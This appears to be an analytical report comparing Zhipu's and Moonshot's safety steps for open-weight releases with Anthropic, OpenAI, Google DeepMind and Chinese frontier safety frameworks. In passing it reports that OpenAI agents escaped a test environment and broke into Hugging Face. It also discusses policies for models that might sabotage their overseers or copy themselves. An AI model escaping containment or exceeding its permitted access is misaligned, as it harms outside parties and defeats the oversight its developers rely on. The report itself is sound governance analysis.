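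Such a threshold does not seem to have caused the delay. The model card gives no score at which Zhipu would hold back weights, and Tse and colleagues cite none either. Zhipu seems to have reacted to a surprising result. It is even harder to say what could have stopped the release. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu published the weights once its evaluations and preparations were complete, but completing the evaluations does not mean the model passed them. The model card contains no safety evaluation results and no criterion for release. Zhipu could presumably have waited longer if a partner had found something alarming, but it had promised a release date without promising that the model would meet any standard first.

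A researcher at Concordia AI said the decision showed that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. To the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying a weight release before. If that is right, the precedent matters, because a company that has delayed one model for safety will find it harder to call such delays impractical next time. But Concordia AI was not a detached observer, since it later published a framework with Zhipu that uses this release as an example of good practice.

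Critics focused on the outcome of the process. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI is a competitor, and its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, has expressed a similar concern. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the institute describing the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a two-week delay changes little.

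Tests of another Chinese model suggest that the immediate danger may be smaller than feared. In July, American and British government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This is only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Zhipu's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. The evaluators still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

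### Zhipu's case for openness

Zhipu argues that openness is itself a form of protection. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes an internal memo in which the founder, Tang Jie, wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. At the GLM-5.3 launch, the company said an open world must also have "an open shield". It reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan maintainers' code for more.

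The best evidence for this view comes from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle attack code, and they may not want to send details of a breach to another company. But this supports giving defenders capable models, which Zhipu's partner programme was already doing without a public release. The open shield also works only if people install the fixes. Finding thousands of flaws is quick compared with repairing them, and two weeks is a short head start for volunteer maintainers.

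Zhipu may not have the final say on whether its models' weights are released. Tang's memo became public in July, when Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models. China had introduced new AI export controls by late October, but Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

### Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro

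Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October 2026, before releasing the model's weights, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training as a safeguard. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

Moonshot's measure changed the model itself, so it applies to every downloaded copy, unlike the screening and monitoring on Zhipu's servers. It also seems to have done little harm to the model's coding ability, since Moonshot still presents it as a rival to the best American models at coding. But the effect was modest. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model's. The removal cut that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

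Hacking ability may be especially hard to prevent by filtering training data. Making a pathogen depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can try to leave out, whereas attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it. A developer that wants an excellent programming model will therefore probably struggle to keep it from becoming competent at hacking. For example, training GLM-5.3 to code and find software flaws also more than doubled its score for exploiting them.

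It is also unclear when Moonshot did the filtering. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from that later stage, and the base kept whatever it had already learned about attacks. The framework's confidence in filtering rests on studies of models that were never trained on the hazardous material, so the results may not apply to this model.

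Maier reports that Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone who has the weights can test how durable the reduction is. The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot trained it, but the framework's worst-case test depends on the score after a capable team has tried to restore what Moonshot removed.

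## How specific the Chinese documents are compared with Western frameworks

Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot filtered its training data, though no published rule required them to. The leading American developers do publish such rules, but the rules mostly describe the result a safeguard should achieve and leave the method open. The Shanghai framework is about as specific as its Western counterparts on dangerous models kept on a company's own servers, and the bigger difference is that the Western companies wrote their frameworks to cover their own models.

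### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic used to make deployment conditional on safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after adding stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, and testing it again.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced this split. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety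 research.

Anthropic's own plans are most specific for a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers, which screen requests and answers, at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It also lists access controls, red teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and security measures. It may replace any of these safeguards with an equally strong alternative.

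The plans are less specific for other risks. For models that might sabotage the people relying on them, Anthropic promises to report on the models' behaviour, how it monitors them and the level of risk. For models that could automate AI research, it lists ambitious projects, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. Its recommendations for the industry are mostly objectives. For example, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

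Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause in Version 3.0. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong safety argument, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

In exchange, Anthropic added a public risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Later revisions both strengthened and weakened oversight. Since a change in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, can demand an external review of a risk report. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, but it reduced guaranteed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

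Anthropic (2026) said it wanted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, partly accepts this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

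### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

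*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models with High capability in some detail but does not commit to them. OpenAI is firmer on security, where it requires independent audits. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

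Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also moved persuasion risks out to the company's other policies, whereas the Shanghai framework has a red line for large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its firmest requirements concern theft of the model's weights, and it sets them using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that ranks security by the most capable attacker it can stop. Stelling and colleagues found that, for safeguards against misuse by customers, an earlier version listed only measures the company "may include".

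Google DeepMind tightened its framework in the latest revision, adding "tracked capability levels" in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, post updated 17 April 2026). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The new version also raises security for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

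However, both companies have loosened their pledges to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade AI companies. One reviewer found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments.

### A hosted model that helps with cyberattacks

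If a company's tests showed that a model it hosts on its own servers gives attackers serious help, the four frameworks would handle the result quite differently.

| Framework | Trigger | Named safeguards | Who decides | Is the author bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold; a separate compliance framework grades cyber capability in tiers | None specific to cyber | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy is voluntary; California law backs the compliance framework |
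| OpenAI, version 2 | High cyber capability | Security controls and misuse safeguards, with the details left open | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse them | By a voluntary promise about its own models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical capability level for cyber | A minimum security level; possible deployment measures | Unclear which body could overrule executives | By a voluntary promise about its own models |
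| Shanghai, version 2.0 | Yellow or red line for cyber offence | Yellow: identity checks, API limits, oversight of deployment. Red: suspension | The developer's own committees | Only a developer that adopts it is |

The Shanghai framework is the most concrete about handling customers, and its identity checks are easier for outsiders to verify than OpenAI's promise to minimise the risk sufficiently. But none of its three yellow-zone measures stops a thief from copying the weights, and a stolen copy would make all three useless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind put more emphasis on security. Even a developer that plans to publish the weights needs to protect them until it has finished testing.

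Anthropic's main policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not for cyber offence, which Anthropic deals with in a Frontier Compliance Framework written for regulators. The omission is surprising because Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them. The Future of Life Institute counts Mythos among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Like Zhipu with GLM-5.3, Anthropic was cautious about a risk for which its main policy sets no threshold, so someone who had read only that policy could not have predicted what the company would do.

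OpenAI has tended to specify its safeguards in detail as its models approach a capability threshold. When its models neared High capability in biology in June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security controls. OpenAI says it is applying the same principle to the cyber abilities of models like Astra. This gives the company time to choose safeguards that suit the model, but outsiders learn what those safeguards are shortly before they are needed.

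### Three outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

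The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Its panel of seven experts used evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The index's section on safety frameworks adapts SaferAI's indicators, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

| Company | SaferAI overall score | SaferAI score for safeguards | Future of Life Institute framework grade |
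|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D |
| Zhipu | Not scored | Not scored | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | F |

SaferAI did not score any Chinese company because none had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. xAI's weak framework also earned it little credit, as its grade was only one step above that of Zhipu, which had not published one.

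METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve companies without scoring them. All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. These counts are a poor measure of how strong the commitments are, because a firm promise to halt and a heavily qualified one are counted the same way.

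None of the three assessments grades the Shanghai framework, the open-weight framework or TC260's guidance. The Future of Life Institute's evidence also predates GLM-5.3 and Zhipu's work on the open-weight framework. SaferAI gave its top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. SaferAI also scored only the commitments in the frameworks. A Chinese company's low grade is therefore good evidence that the company has published little, but much weaker evidence about what it does.

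### Whether to fix safeguards early

Specifying safeguards in advance lets outsiders check on a developer and leaves it less room to relax those safeguards before a launch. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained numerical thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues could point this out only because xAI had written the numbers down.

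xAI still released the model despite the numbers, and Anthropic's earlier rule didn't stop it from rewriting its policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause. Voluntary rules seem to do more to reveal when a company weakens its commitments than to prevent it. That is still useful, particularly when a company publishes a record of its changes, as Anthropic does.

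Anthropic's record also contains the best evidence against fixing rules in advance. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently at a certain level. A year later the company decided that this level of ability didn't justify them, and used the threshold to trigger more testing instead. It had also promised to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy's web page that it once finished three days late, and says the delay produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. These are real cases of fixed rules fitting badly, although Anthropic was judging rules that constrained its own work.

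A fixed list can also miss the risk, as the Shanghai framework's identity checks do when a model tries to copy itself.

The case for flexibility depends on being able to change a safeguard later. Anthropic can quickly replace a weak classifier on its own servers, but no developer can replace one in copies that users have already downloaded. The argument against fixing a list of safeguards in advance is therefore weakest for open-weight models, the kind Chinese developers most often release, yet the open-weight framework doesn't fix a list either.

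Developers could avoid much of the dilemma by committing to a measurable result. A company might promise that no more than 1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards will succeed, and use whatever methods achieve that. Stelling and colleagues suggest this kind of target but found no framework that set one. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers as robust as the first generation comes fairly close, but an outsider would need test results for both generations to check it.

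### What European and Californian rules require

Western developers now write frameworks partly to comply with regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. According to the Code's rule on thresholds, which METR quotes, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Shanghai red lines describe harmful outcomes, so a developer would have to translate them into capability tests to satisfy this rule.

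California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Neither threshold rule specifies which safeguard a developer must use at a given level. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praises the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the European Code, with placeholder sections for a developer to fill in. The rules require companies to write down their approach, but a vague approach may meet many of the requirements.

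The Californian and European rules have also led companies to keep two policies. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A company can therefore loosen its better-known policy without necessarily changing the one that regulators enforce.

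### Why Chinese companies publish less

A common explanation is that Chinese companies treat safety as regulatory compliance. Asia Society heard this at the 2026 World AI Conference. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view, attributing Zhipu's rating largely to China's regulatory environment and calling the company's deference to government guidance passive. The evidence is reasonable for Zhipu, which answered the institute's survey, but weaker for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not. The institute's index gives all three companies the same assessment on this point, word for word.

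Compliance can't be the whole explanation, because Western companies respond to regulation too. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Regulators' requirements may matter more than companies' willingness to exceed them. California requires a published framework, while TC260's guidance is voluntary and assigns no measures to its risk grades. This fits the recent pattern well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic and others began publishing frameworks in 2023, before these laws existed. Regulation also doesn't guarantee publication, since Mistral, based in France, had no published framework by June 2026.

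Some Chinese companies may have better procedures than they publish. The Future of Life Institute credits Zhipu with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use. This supports the idea in Zhipu's case, but a few internal measures don't amount to a complete unpublished framework. The institute also gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge every company by the Western habit of publishing voluntary policies.

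Asia Society's contacts also mentioned American chip restrictions, but these are a weaker explanation. The restrictions could explain why a company tests less, but writing down what it will do when a test goes badly takes hardly any computing power.

Open weights explain part of the difference in content, mainly by changing which commitments are worth making. A developer that releases its weights has little use for a long policy on customer accounts, for example. But it can still make commitments, as Meta did by publishing a framework while it was releasing open models.
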